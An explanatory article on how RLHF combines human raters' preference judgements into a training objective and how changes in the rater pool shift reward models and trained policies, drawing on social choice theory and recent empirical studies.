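# Aggregating human preferences for AI training when the rater population changes

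## How raters' judgements become a training objective

In AI training, preference aggregation means combining many people's judgements of a model's outputs into a single training target. Developers or their contractors pay these people, called raters, to compare or score answers. Raters disagree, often on matters where nobody can show that either side is wrong, and the group changes as firms hire, dismiss and replace them. A developer therefore needs a rule for combining their judgements, and that rule determines how a new rater's arrival affects the existing raters. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group whose members want different things can reach one decision, took its modern form in the 1950s. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) urged AI developers to draw on it.

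### From a comparison to a trained model

A language model is first trained to predict text, so it reproduces the patterns in its training data, including harmful ones. Developers correct this largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers the model with people's judgements of its answers. They rely on judgements because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference data as a proxy for wishes that no one can model precisely.

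A rater sees a prompt and two answers. For example, a tenant asks what to do about a landlord who has kept the deposit. One answer lists the legal steps, and the other offers sympathy and suggests a phone call. The rater marks the first as better. The developer stores the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, and repeats this with many other prompts and raters.

Next the developer fits a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. The raters supplied choices and no numbers, so the developer needs an assumption that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write y ≻ y′ for "a rater prefers answer y to answer y′", and r(y) for the reward of y:

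P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The modelled chance that a rater prefers y depends only on how far y's reward exceeds that of y′. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

For each stored comparison, the fitting procedure computes a penalty of log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The penalty is about 0.13 when d is 2, and about 2.13 when d is −2, meaning the rejected answer has the higher reward. The procedure adjusts the reward model to make the total penalty as small as it can. Because the formula uses only differences in reward, adding 10 to every reward changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons alone cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale.

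The last step changes the language model itself. Such a model has no fixed answer to a prompt. It draws one at random, some answers being likelier than others, and in this technical sense it is a policy: a lottery over responses for every prompt. Training looks for the policy that does best on this objective:

maximise E[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π is the policy, π_base is the starting model, and E[r(y)] is the average reward of the answers that π produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, so the second term penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. The number β sets how much movement the developer tolerates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal solution, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old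 probability times e^(β·r(y)). Suppose two answers start at 50% each and their rewards differ by 0.2. With β at 1, the better answer rises to 55%; with β at 20, it rises to 98%. When β is large, a small error in combining the raters' judgements can therefore change the model's behaviour a lot.

Variants of this method still depend on somebody's judgement. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), comparisons and rubrics, which are checklists a judge uses to grade an answer, are the dominant forms of supervision in fields where correctness cannot be checked automatically.

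### One truth or many opinions

Bradley–Terry fitting makes sense if every prompt has a best answer that raters perceive imperfectly. A 73 to 27 split then reflects errors in their judgement, and more comparisons improve the estimate. Conitzer and colleagues point out that RLHF assumes a true reward of this kind. If raters want different things, the same procedure resolves their disagreement by a rule that nobody consciously chose.

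The theoretical justification for a single score is also weaker than it looks. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that one utility function can represent a person's preferences if these are complete, transitive, continuous and independent of irrelevant mixtures. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, raters fall short of these conditions because their preferences drift during labelling, change with the framing, and sometimes form cycles. The theorem also concerns only one person, so it provides no common scale for a pool of raters, even if each rater is consistent.

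*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of the information lost by pooling raters. Half the raters value answers A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half value them at 0, ½ and 1. The pool splits evenly on every pair, so a reward model trained on it would score all three answers equally. Yet B is a compromise worth ½ to everybody, while A or C alone leaves half the raters with nothing. An even lottery between A and C would do as well as B on average. When rewards are equal and training penalises departures from the starting model, the best policy is the starting model itself. If that model happened to produce A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the first half of the raters would get an average value of 0.85 and the second half 0.15, even though the pool was perfectly balanced.

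The even split could also mean that every rater is indifferent. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish a pool of indifferent people from a pool of people who strongly disagree. Heavy disagreement is not rare. On a public dataset that *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines, two domain experts judging the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time.

Under idealised conditions, the implicit rule for combining raters' judgements is a Borda count, which scores an option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. Other rules would pick different winners from the same judgements, and Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, treats the choice of rule as a value judgement. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), when the raters are an unrepresentative pool of contractors, the outcome reflects that implicit rule and should not be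 taken for the preferences of society.

### Why the pool keeps changing

Commercial rater pools are unstable, which matters if the result depends on who is in the pool. In September 2025, for example, xAI laid off 500 of the people who trained its chatbot Grok, told generalists that it no longer needed most of their positions, and promised a tenfold increase in specialists, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). From the start of 2026 it sought accountants, scientists and comedians, but it had paused that hiring by early June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). It had laid off more people in March, and it paused hiring partly because its personnel department was overloaded, according to Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok*. Days later,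 Liang's *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (2026) reported that xAI was recruiting for the Chinese market.

The rater population can change for reasons unrelated to anyone's judgements. Arends (2026) reported in *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* that the outsourcing firm Sama, which supplied trainers for Meta's AI systems from Nairobi, made more than 1,000 workers redundant in April 2026 after Meta ended its engagement there. Developers also widen the pool on purpose. OpenAI, for example, recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank four answers to each of up to 20 prompts.

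New raters may also be language models, which can rank answers more cheaply than people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) cites early studies in which feedback from language models performed as well as human feedback or better. Whether a language model belongs in the rater pool depends on what one thinks raters contribute.

### What it means to add a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters may play, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. Adding a rater means something different in each.

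Under extension, raters stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every answer. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project worked largely this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they generally screened out applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. New raters are extra labour under this approach, so designers may drop those who disagree with them and have no reason to want a pool that represents the public.

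Treating a rater's judgement as evidence means taking it as a reason to believe something. If the question is factual, Condorcet's jury theorem applies, and adding raters makes the majority verdict more accurate, provided that each rater is right more often than chance and they err independently. If each is right 60% of the time, three raters reach the right majority verdict about 65% of the time, and eleven about 75%. If the question is what a community finds offensive, the pool is more like a poll, and matching the community's proportions matters more than size. Adding raters from an already overrepresented group would make the estimate worse.

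On the authority view, raters have a say because of whom they represent. Coyne compares the pool to a "mini-legislature", whose standing comes from random, representative selection and from the developer's consent to be bound. Adding a rater is then more like adding a seat, which dilutes the votes of existing raters. If the developer picked the new rater for convenience, the addition also weakens the pool's claim to speak for anyone. Actual consultations often give participants less authority than this. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people, compared their views with its own written rules for model behaviour, and adopted some changes where the two differed, but it kept the final decision.

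Coyne would let the role of raters' judgements vary with the task. They would serve as evidence about whether a medical dosage is accurate, as authority on whether a model should take sides in a political controversy, and mostly as an extension of the designers' judgement on the model's tone. That seems right, and it means that incumbent raters' interests matter only when they represent people with a claim on how the model behaves. Raters who only measure something or imitate the designers have nothing at stake in the model when a new rater joins.

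### Three rules for combining utilities

Gains and losses can be measured as changes in utility, a number for how good one rater considers an outcome. A policy's utility is the average over its responses, weighted by their probabilities. If a rater assigns a utility of 1 to the tenant's legal list and 0.2 to the sympathetic reply, a policy that gives the list 75% of the time and the sympathetic reply otherwise has a utility of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8 for that rater.

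Suppose now that two raters face three possible policies:

| Policy | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Q | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| R | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

The utilitarian rule chooses the policy with the largest sum of utilities, which is P (6 + 1 = 7). Its best-known defence is a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to RLHF. The theorem shows that society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both rank lotteries consistently, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is.

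The egalitarian rule chooses the policy whose worst-off rater does best. Here that is R, whose worst-off rater gets 2.5, compared with 2 and 1 under the other policies. Leximin refines this rule by breaking ties: it compares the second worst-off raters, then the third, and so on.

The Nash product rule chooses the policy with the largest product of the raters' utilities. Here that is Q, since 4 × 2 = 8, and Q also has the largest sum of log utilities. The product depends on proportional changes, so it rises in the move from P to Q, which reduces the first rater's utility by a third and doubles the second's. It falls in the move from Q to R, which reduces the first rater's utility by more than another third and raises the second's by only a quarter. The rule is named after the mathematician John Nash but does not involve his equilibrium, unlike the training method called Nash learning from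 human feedback.

Zhong and colleagues place the utilitarian, Nash product and egalitarian rules in one family with a parameter α, which is 1 for the utilitarian rule, 0 for the Nash product, and approaches minus infinity for the egalitarian rule. Lower values of α give more priority to raters who are worse off. In this form, all three rules give every rater equal weight, which Zhong and colleagues describe as itself a normative choice.

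### Dividing a fixed amount and sharing one model

A newcomer's effect on a group's existing members depends on what the group has to share. Sometimes this is a fixed amount. Three raters who split a $1,200 bonus equally get $400 each, but if a fourth joins with an equal claim and the bonus stays the same, each gets $300. The original three all lose money, and a fair rule can do little more than spread the loss among them. Much of the older theory of growing populations is about problems of this kind.

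A trained model differs from the bonus because everyone gets the whole model. Suppose there are two raters and two answers, and each rater values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. The Nash product rule gives each answer a probability of ½, so each rater has a utility of ½. If a third rater joins who agrees with the first, the probabilities become ⅔ and ⅓, so the first rater gains and the second loses. Each original rater's share of the vote falls from ½ to ⅓, as their share of the bonus would. But a vote matters to a rater only as a way to get a model they like, and a vote from someone who agrees with them works as well as their own.

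The newcomer may also help to build a better model. Zhong and colleagues bound the error in estimating each party's rewards, where a party is one rater or a group with common preferences. They assume that all parties judge answers by the same few features but weight them differently. Part of the bound shrinks as more parties contribute their own comparisons, because everyone's data help to estimate the shared features. A newcomer can therefore improve the developer's estimate of an incumbent's preferences even if the two disagree. But if the newcomer cares about something that no incumbent does, the developer has more to learn, and the bound can get worse.

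## What standard training does when the pool changes

Standard training combines every rater's labels into one dataset and fits a single reward model to it. A change in the rater pool affects the AI only by changing that dataset. New raters add labels, and the labels of raters who have left keep counting until the developer deletes them or newer labels far outnumber them. The effect on the model depends on the voting rule implicit in the fitting procedure.

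### Why the reward model ranks by Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that Bradley–Terry training on a mixed pool ranks responses by Borda count. The proof assumes enough labels to know how raters split on every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score. According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation behind the proof already appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

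Fix one prompt. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of labels that favour y over z, and suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison at random from the same set. Now raise the reward of one response y by a tiny amount. The average penalty changes at a rate proportional to

average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

This is the win rate that the model predicts for y minus the win rate that y really has. At the best fit it must be zero, or a small change in r(y) would reduce the penalty further. So every response satisfies

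average over z of P(y ≻ z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is how often y beats a randomly drawn rival, which is its Borda score up to a constant. The right side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y). A response with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward. This result does not require raters to share a view or their disagreements to be errors.

Some developers have several raters judge each pair before training and keep only the majority's choice. Each comparison then counts as a win or a loss, and a response's score depends on how many others it beats. Halpern and colleagues point out that this is the Copeland rule. A 51–49 majority therefore has the same effect as a 99–1 majority.

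### Thirty newcomers and a different winner

Suppose 60 raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A. Each rater gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. Then 30 more raters join and rank them A, B, C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 raters (A, B, C) | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 raters (B, C, A) | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| **100 raters** | **120** | **140** | **40** |
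| 30 newcomers (A, B, C) | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| **130 raters** | **180** | **170** | **40** |

B wins at first and A wins afterwards. The scores tie at 160 after twenty newcomers, and the twenty-first puts A ahead. For the 40 raters in the minority, the winner changes from their favourite response to their least favourite, although none of them has changed a label.

B's first win may look odd, since 60 of the 100 raters put A first. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, build a similar case with five people and three colours, and count it as a defect of standard training that the majority's favourite loses. In B's favour, no rater puts it last, and Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as rewarding broad acceptability, at the risk of favouring bland responses. B is the better choice for the pool as a whole if the 60 like it almost as much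 as A, but A is better if they barely tolerate B. The developer cannot tell from the rankings which is true.

Under the Copeland rule A wins both times, because it beats B and C by majority before and after the newcomers arrive. But enough newcomers can change the Copeland winner too. If 21 newcomers had instead ranked B first, C second and A last, A's 60–40 majority over B would have become a 61–60 majority for B. A would also have lost to C, dropping from first place to last.

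Borda scores depend on the list of responses as well as on the raters. If a fourth response is added that is a near-copy of C, and everybody ranks it just below C, then with 130 raters A has 270 points and B has 300, so B still wins. It would now take 61 newcomers instead of 21 to make A the winner, although nobody has changed their opinion of A or B. Halpern and colleagues think this weakness matters for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. A known remedy gives less weight to responses that are close to many others, but the developer must then decide what counts as close.

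### The weight of a rater is the number of labels

P(y ≻ z) is a share of labels, and the fitting procedure doesn't record who gave them, so a rater's influence on a pair is their share of the labels on it. In the example above, ten newcomers who each label three times as much as an incumbent have the same effect as thirty ordinary ones, and A wins. Thirty newcomers who each label half as much count as fifteen. The scores are then 150 for A and 155 for B, so B stays ahead. A developer who pays by the task, or gives one contractor longer hours, is therefore also affecting how much each rater's preferences count.

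Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, make this precise for models that choose between two options. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the model meets the same mix of questions in use as in training. Pooled training then has the same average effect on each person's welfare as a lottery over labellers. For each question, the lottery draws one of the people who labelled it, with chances proportional to their number of labels, and gives that person's answer. These chances can differ from question to question, so specialists hired to label medical prompts may dominate those prompts and have little influence on anything else.

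On average, the lottery gives each group a say in proportion to its labels, but it does not protect individuals. Wojtowicz and colleagues modelled the preferences of 2,387 annotators over language-model responses, and under pooled training some annotators were worse off than if the model had picked between the two options at random.

### How strong optimisation magnifies a small change

The proportional result holds for a model that follows the fitted probabilities as they are. Developers usually optimize further by setting a high β, which lets the policy move further from the starting model.

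Take two answers that the starting model gives equally often, and let s be the share of labels that favour the first. The best-fitting reward gap is log(s / (1 − s)), so the trained policy gives the first answer with odds of

(s / (1 − s))^β

When β is 1, the policy's probability of giving each answer matches the share of labels that favor it. When β is 20, a shift from 49% to 51% in the share of labels favoring the first answer, which a handful of new raters could cause, raises the policy's probability of giving that answer from 31% to 69%.

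The example with A, B and C behaves the same way. If each pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting reward for B is 0.31 above that for A with the first hundred raters, and 0.12 below it once the thirty newcomers join. Suppose the starting model gives all three responses equally often. With β at 1, adding the newcomers moves B from 51% to 43% and A from 38% to 49%. With β at 20, B falls from 99.8% to 8% and A rises from 0.2% to 92%, so newcomers who make up less than a quarter of the enlarged pool change nearly all of the model's behaviour on this prompt.

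### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Sometimes the pooled labels contain no best response. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses. Two-thirds of the labels favour y₁ over y₂, two-thirds favour y₂ over y₃, and two-thirds favour y₃ over y₁. To match these shares, the reward would have to drop by log 2, or about 0.69, at each step from y₁ to y₂ to y₃ and back to y₁. But the changes around a loop must add up to zero, so no set of rewards fits. Such a cycle can arise even when every rater is consistent. A more detailed reward model does not fix the problem and can make it worse, because there are more cycles among the responses it tells apart.

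In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) train a preference model instead of giving each response a single score. The model takes two responses and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer the first. They then look for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time when compared with those of any other policy. In one version of the training, the policy writes one response, a blend of the current policy and the starting model writes another, and the reward is the predicted chance that the first response wins. The end point is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick a policy, meaning that neither player can gain by switching policies alone.

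Social choice theorists call this target a maximal lottery. It is a set of probabilities over responses such that, if one response is drawn from it and another from any rival lottery, on average at least as many people prefer the first as the second. Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965 and Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that Nash learning approximates it. If one response beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery gives that response all the probability. With the 130 raters, that response is A both before and after the newcomers join. If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery spreads the probability over several responses.

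Munos and colleagues use a cycle of preferences to show how differently the two methods react to a changing pool. They imagine three types of rater, each with a firm preference on one pair and no opinion on the others. Type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. Suppose the pool has 98 raters of type 1 and 101 of each other type, and then nine more of type 1 join.

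| | 98 / 101 / 101 raters | 107 / 101 / 101 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | y₁ | y₂ |
| Lowest reward | y₂ | y₁ |
| Nash equilibrium: y₁ | 33.7% | 32.7% |
| Nash equilibrium: y₂ | 33.7% | 32.7% |
| Nash equilibrium: y₃ | 32.7% | 34.6% |

A policy that only maximises reward switches from always giving y₁ to always giving y₂, while the Nash equilibrium hardly changes. Munos and colleagues conclude that Nash learning reflects a divided population better and is less sensitive to the population's exact make-up.

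Standard training jumps only if it ignores the penalty for leaving the starting model. With the penalty, the change is continuous, and its steepness depends on β. The maximal lottery changes smoothly here only because the preferences form a cycle. With two answers, a shift in the split from 49–51 to 51–49 takes the maximal lottery from never giving the first answer to always giving it. If each group valued only its own answer, maximizing the Nash product would instead divide the probability in proportion to the groups' sizes.

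The nine newcomers prefer y₂ to y₁, but at the new equilibrium both responses lose the same amount of probability to y₃, on which the newcomers have no opinion. As in rock-paper-scissors, each response's probability depends on how lopsided the raters' preference between the other two is. The policy therefore responds gradually to the new raters, but not in the way they wanted.

### How much average welfare the methods can lose

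Both methods learn from raters' choices, which carry little information about how much a rater cares. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) analyze how much average utility this can lose. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, for the worst possible population. They assume that utilities range from 0 to 1 and that each rater chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. The parameter η measures how reliably raters pick the response they like better. At η = 5, a rater picks a response with utility 1 over a response with utility 0 about 99.3% of the time.

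The results turn on one quantity:

K = (η / 2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

For large η, K is roughly η/2. If nothing ties the policy to the starting model, the distortion of standard training is at most K², and for large η it can be about as high as η. The distortion of Nash learning is exactly K. At η = 5, K is about 2.5, so Nash learning always delivers at least 39% of the best possible average utility, while the guarantee for standard training is only 16%.

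No method can guarantee better than K if each rater gives only one comparison. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small group of raters who care intensely about one response and a large group who care very slightly about all the others. With the right proportions, every pair splits 50–50. At η = 5, this happens when 2.5% of raters have a utility of 1 for their preferred response and the rest have a utility of 0.01 for each of the others. The minority's response then has 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but the labels don't show the difference.

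The gap between the methods widens when the policy must stay near the starting model, as it does in practice. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, but the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially in η. In the bad case, raters judge two responses, a and b, almost entirely against a popular third response, c, which the starting model rarely produces. The policy can then only choose between a and b, and the reward model ranks them wrongly because it learned about them from comparisons with c. This requires a mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of standard training can be when the two match.

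These worst cases hold for any population from which the developer draws raters, so they limit how much a change of pool can hurt raters on average. A new pool can still leave some incumbents much worse off.

### Rewards that contradict a unanimous pool

If every rater ranks consistently and prefers y to z, then y has the higher Borda score, and a reward model that can give each response any score will rank y above z. Real reward models compute all scores from one set of parameters, so correcting one score disturbs others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that this can be enough to make a model go against a unanimous preference, using linear reward models, in which the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. For the Bradley–Terry penalty and a wide family of others, the paper constructs a pool in which all raters prefer one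 response to another but the best-fitting weights rank the two the other way round. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) found a wrong parameter value in the proof, but it can be corrected and the theorem stands.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found a simpler construction. Here is a case of that kind, with four answers and two features:

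| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| M | 1 | −1.52 | 0.46 |
| N | 4 | −4.88 | 0.86 |

Two raters care only about detail and rank the answers N, M, L, K. A third cares only about warmth and ranks them L, K, M, N. All three prefer L to K because L has slightly more of both features. Yet the best fit gives detail and warmth each a weight of about −0.8, so K scores higher than L.

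This happens because the raters split two to one on every other pair. The penalty is smallest when M and N have modest leads, and with these features a linear model can produce such leads only if both weights are negative. L and K are almost identical, so ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the penalty. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget, which the fit spends on common comparisons and on pairs that lie far apart.

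Suppose the third rater is a newcomer. The two existing raters agreed on everything, and a model fitted to their labels alone ranks L above K. The newcomer agrees with them about that pair, but adding the newcomer's labels makes the model rank K above L.

Unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy show this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. Majority-voting the labels does not fix linear models either. Ge and colleagues proved that every linear rule that uses only the majority's choices can violate unanimity. Better data does help linear models. Hollender and Kraiczy recover unanimity under suitable assumptions if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two items in every pair are the same distance apart, though real datasets will only approximate these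 conditions.

Raters in a large pool rarely all agree on a pair, so Hollender and Kraiczy apply their result mainly to training that uses a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of raters. But the same pressures can override ordinary majorities. Nasipuri and colleagues tested this on a dataset that records each annotator's choices separately, counting the unanimous and majority preferences that a linear reward model contradicts. A fitting method designed to respect these preferences produced 16% fewer contradictions than the standard Bradley–Terry fit.

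## How much the choice of raters changes the labels

When a developer optimises strongly, a shift of two percentage points in the share of labels favouring one response in a pair can reverse which response the model usually gives. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 help show whether a new rater pool moves labels that much. Labels can change because the raters are different, the same raters judge differently from one day to the next, or the instructions change. Researchers often cannot tell these causes apart, because many public datasets have only one rater per item or don't identify who gave each label.

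### Crowdworkers and experts on the same answers

The simplest test is to have two kinds of rater judge the same items. In MultiPref, a public dataset, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and reports 227 raters in total.

The two experts disagreed on about half the items, so the "expert" label often depends on a tie-breaking rule. To avoid needing one, *Whose Gold?* used the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other. Even there, the two pools gave different labels on 23.6% of items and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Over the full dataset, the share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the tie-breaking rule. The crowdworkers and experts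 disagreed about as often when the two models were far apart in quality as when they were close. In MT-Bench, another dataset, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items.

Yet the ranking of the six models by win rate was the same under either pool's labels. A win rate is an average, so reversals in opposite directions cancel. For example, if a model appears in 1,000 comparisons and the pools pick opposite winners in 92 of them, with 52 reversals helping the model and 40 hurting it, its win rate moves by 1.2 percentage points. In the real data, switching pools moved win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points.

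The ranking stayed the same partly by luck. Two of the models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. When *Whose Gold?* redrew the items at random, at least one model changed position in 28% of the trials. With ten models spread over the same range of win rates, the chance of at least one change would be 86%, and with twenty it would be close to certain.

This cancellation helps a reward model less, because the opposite mistake on a request for a poem does not correct a wrong label on a medical prompt. *Whose Gold?* did not train a reward model, so it is unknown how many of the reversals would carry over to a trained model, though shared parameters would smooth out some of them.

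### Training on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models and collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers that a model without safety filtering had written to prompts about gender, scoring them from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each answer, and their scores differed in 85.3% of cases. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black raters rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white raters did.

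The team then fine-tuned seven models with direct preference optimisation, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and training on white rather than Black raters' scores made a difference of 0.046. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. In the paper, 0.01 is one percentage point, so these effects are modest, but they were consistent across the seven models.

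Raters within the same group also disagreed considerably. On toxicity, agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A new rater from an underrepresented group may therefore have views quite different from the group's average.

How the team used the ratings affected the models more than the choice of raters did. The table shows the change in toxicity score relative to a model without fine-tuning.

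| Treatment of the toxicity ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings kept, 5-point scale | −0.242 |
| All ratings kept, 3-point scale | −0.225 |
| All ratings kept, yes/no scale | −0.198 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote for each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's score for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than taking a majority vote did, which is more than twice the gap between training on women's and on men's ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Some of the effect probably comes from the amount of data, since the rule requiring full agreement discards most of the answers. But the amount of data cannot explain all of it, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and did almost as well as keeping every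 rating. The experiment did not measure whether a larger drop in toxicity brought the model closer to what the raters wanted.

### How many raters each item needs

Researchers commonly collect three to five ratings per item and take the most common answer. With a fixed budget, a developer could instead assign one rater to each of many items, or many raters to each of a few. In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology compared these options by simulation.

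They fitted a statistical model to five sets of human ratings, covering toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations, offensive content judged in 21 countries, and two questions about job-related tweets. They then simulated two AI systems, one that drew its answers from the same distribution as the human raters and one that drew from a noisier version. They measured how many ratings they needed to show that the first system was better at the usual 5% significance level.

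The result depended on the metric. Accuracy measures whether a system's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. Total variation compares the full distribution of answers, so it distinguishes a 60–40 split from a 90–10 one.

| Ratings | Accuracy: total needed | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total needed | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
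| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive content | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For comparing two systems by accuracy, one or two raters per item were usually best. More raters make the most common answer easier for both systems to predict, which narrows the gap between them, and leave money for fewer items. For comparing them by total variation, many raters were best, because a single rating doesn't show how opinions are split.

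The large numbers in the last column call for caution. With 1,000 ratings and 120 raters per item, the test covers only about eight items, which is very few for a system that will face thousands of kinds of prompt. In the same study, the number of raters per item that gave the narrowest confidence interval for total variation was between one and eight. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion, but that advice depends on both the statistical test and the measure. The team has not checked its results on newly collected ratings.

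*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once each gives a more stable ranking of systems than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that its measure of average error required at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items.

The simulator treats every rating as if it came from a new person, but real raters judge many items and bring the same leanings to each. A follow-up by Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave them. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated batches of 20 comments. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the analysis ignored this and 2,500 when it kept the batches together.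 The chatbot safety data come from the *DICES Dataset* (2023), in which 123 American raters, recruited across 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity, all rated the same 350 conversations. Tracking those raters across conversations raised the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100 on the average-error measure.

When a strict rater leaves the pool, every item they judged loses a strict rating, so a few departures can shift many labels in the same direction. However, none of these studies trained a reward model, which can combine ratings from similar prompts, so their results don't measure how many raters training needs.

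### When a simple average predicts the population poorly

Developers often want a small pool of raters to represent a larger population. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) tested how well averaging does this. Thirty-nine crowdworkers in Thailand used an 11-point scale to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives at holiday gatherings. The researchers treated 19 of the workers as the population and tried to predict the spread of their answers from those of some of the other 20.

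The researchers compared two ways to estimate a population's answers from a small group's. Averaging takes the share of the group that gave each answer and pulls it slightly towards a typical spread of answers. A small neural network instead learns from other questions how the group's answers relate to the population's. When the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no, the network needed about 17 people to match an average over 18. On a five-point scale it needed about ten, and on the full 11-point scale it needed 54% fewer people than averaging.

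Averaging does worse on finer scales because it ignores how far each score is from the cutoff. To estimate how many people would score 2 or lower, for example, it only counts the raters who did. But the network can learn that when a habitually harsh rater gives a mildly negative score, other people will probably be positive. Yes-or-no answers don't contain this extra information.

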